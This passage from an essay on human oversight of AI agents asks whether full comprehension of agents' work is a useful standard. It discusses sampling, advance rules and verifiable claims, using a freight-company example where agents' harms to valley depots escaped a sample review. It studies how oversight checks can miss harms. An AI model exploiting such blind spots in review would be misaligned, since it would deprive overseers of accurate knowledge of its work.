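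| Rules approved in advance | To understand the rules and foresee their main effects | Unforeseen actions, and harmful results of following the rules |
| Limits to legible conduct | To follow the work and accept slower or weaker results | Combined effects of steps that are each easy to follow |

### Is full comprehension still worth aiming at?

Mathematicians have had to consider this question. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of the field, holds that human understanding remains paramount. The advisory group nevertheless sets out how companies should release proofs that nobody understands yet. It wants companies to write the proofs up properly, have a computer check them where possible, and help pay for the work of understanding them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published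 in October 2026, calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. Here companies can release a result before people comprehend it, and comprehension is a goal for people to pursue afterward.

The same approach can also help the freight company. An owner who keeps trying to understand the agents' work may discover concerns that were on nobody's list, while one who is satisfied once the sample is clean and the rules are intact has no reason to look further. The ideal also helps expose the faults of the weaker standards. We need to know about the valley to say that the sample of 300 contracts failed, and the owner who read the sample did not know about it.

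However, a theorem will still be there when people come to understand it, whereas the depots in the valley may have closed by then. Getting closer to an ideal also doesn't always give a better result. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this point, the theory of the second best. If one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, coming as close as possible to the others may make things worse. An owner with a free week could read another 480 contracts and comprehend slightly more of the month, or could spend 12 minutes on the phone with a shopkeeper in each of 200 randomly chosen towns, about 13 of which would be in the valley.

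We can also see that the calls are the better choice without describing perfect comprehension. To compare them with the extra contracts, we only need to imagine an owner who knows about the valley and ask which method would have found it. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about justice. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

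The ideal can do harm if people claim that conduct has met it. A company could announce that its owner, if fully informed, would approve of the month's work, and nobody could show otherwise. It would be much easier to check a claim that the agents notified every customer 30 days before cutting a service, or that the owner called 200 towns.
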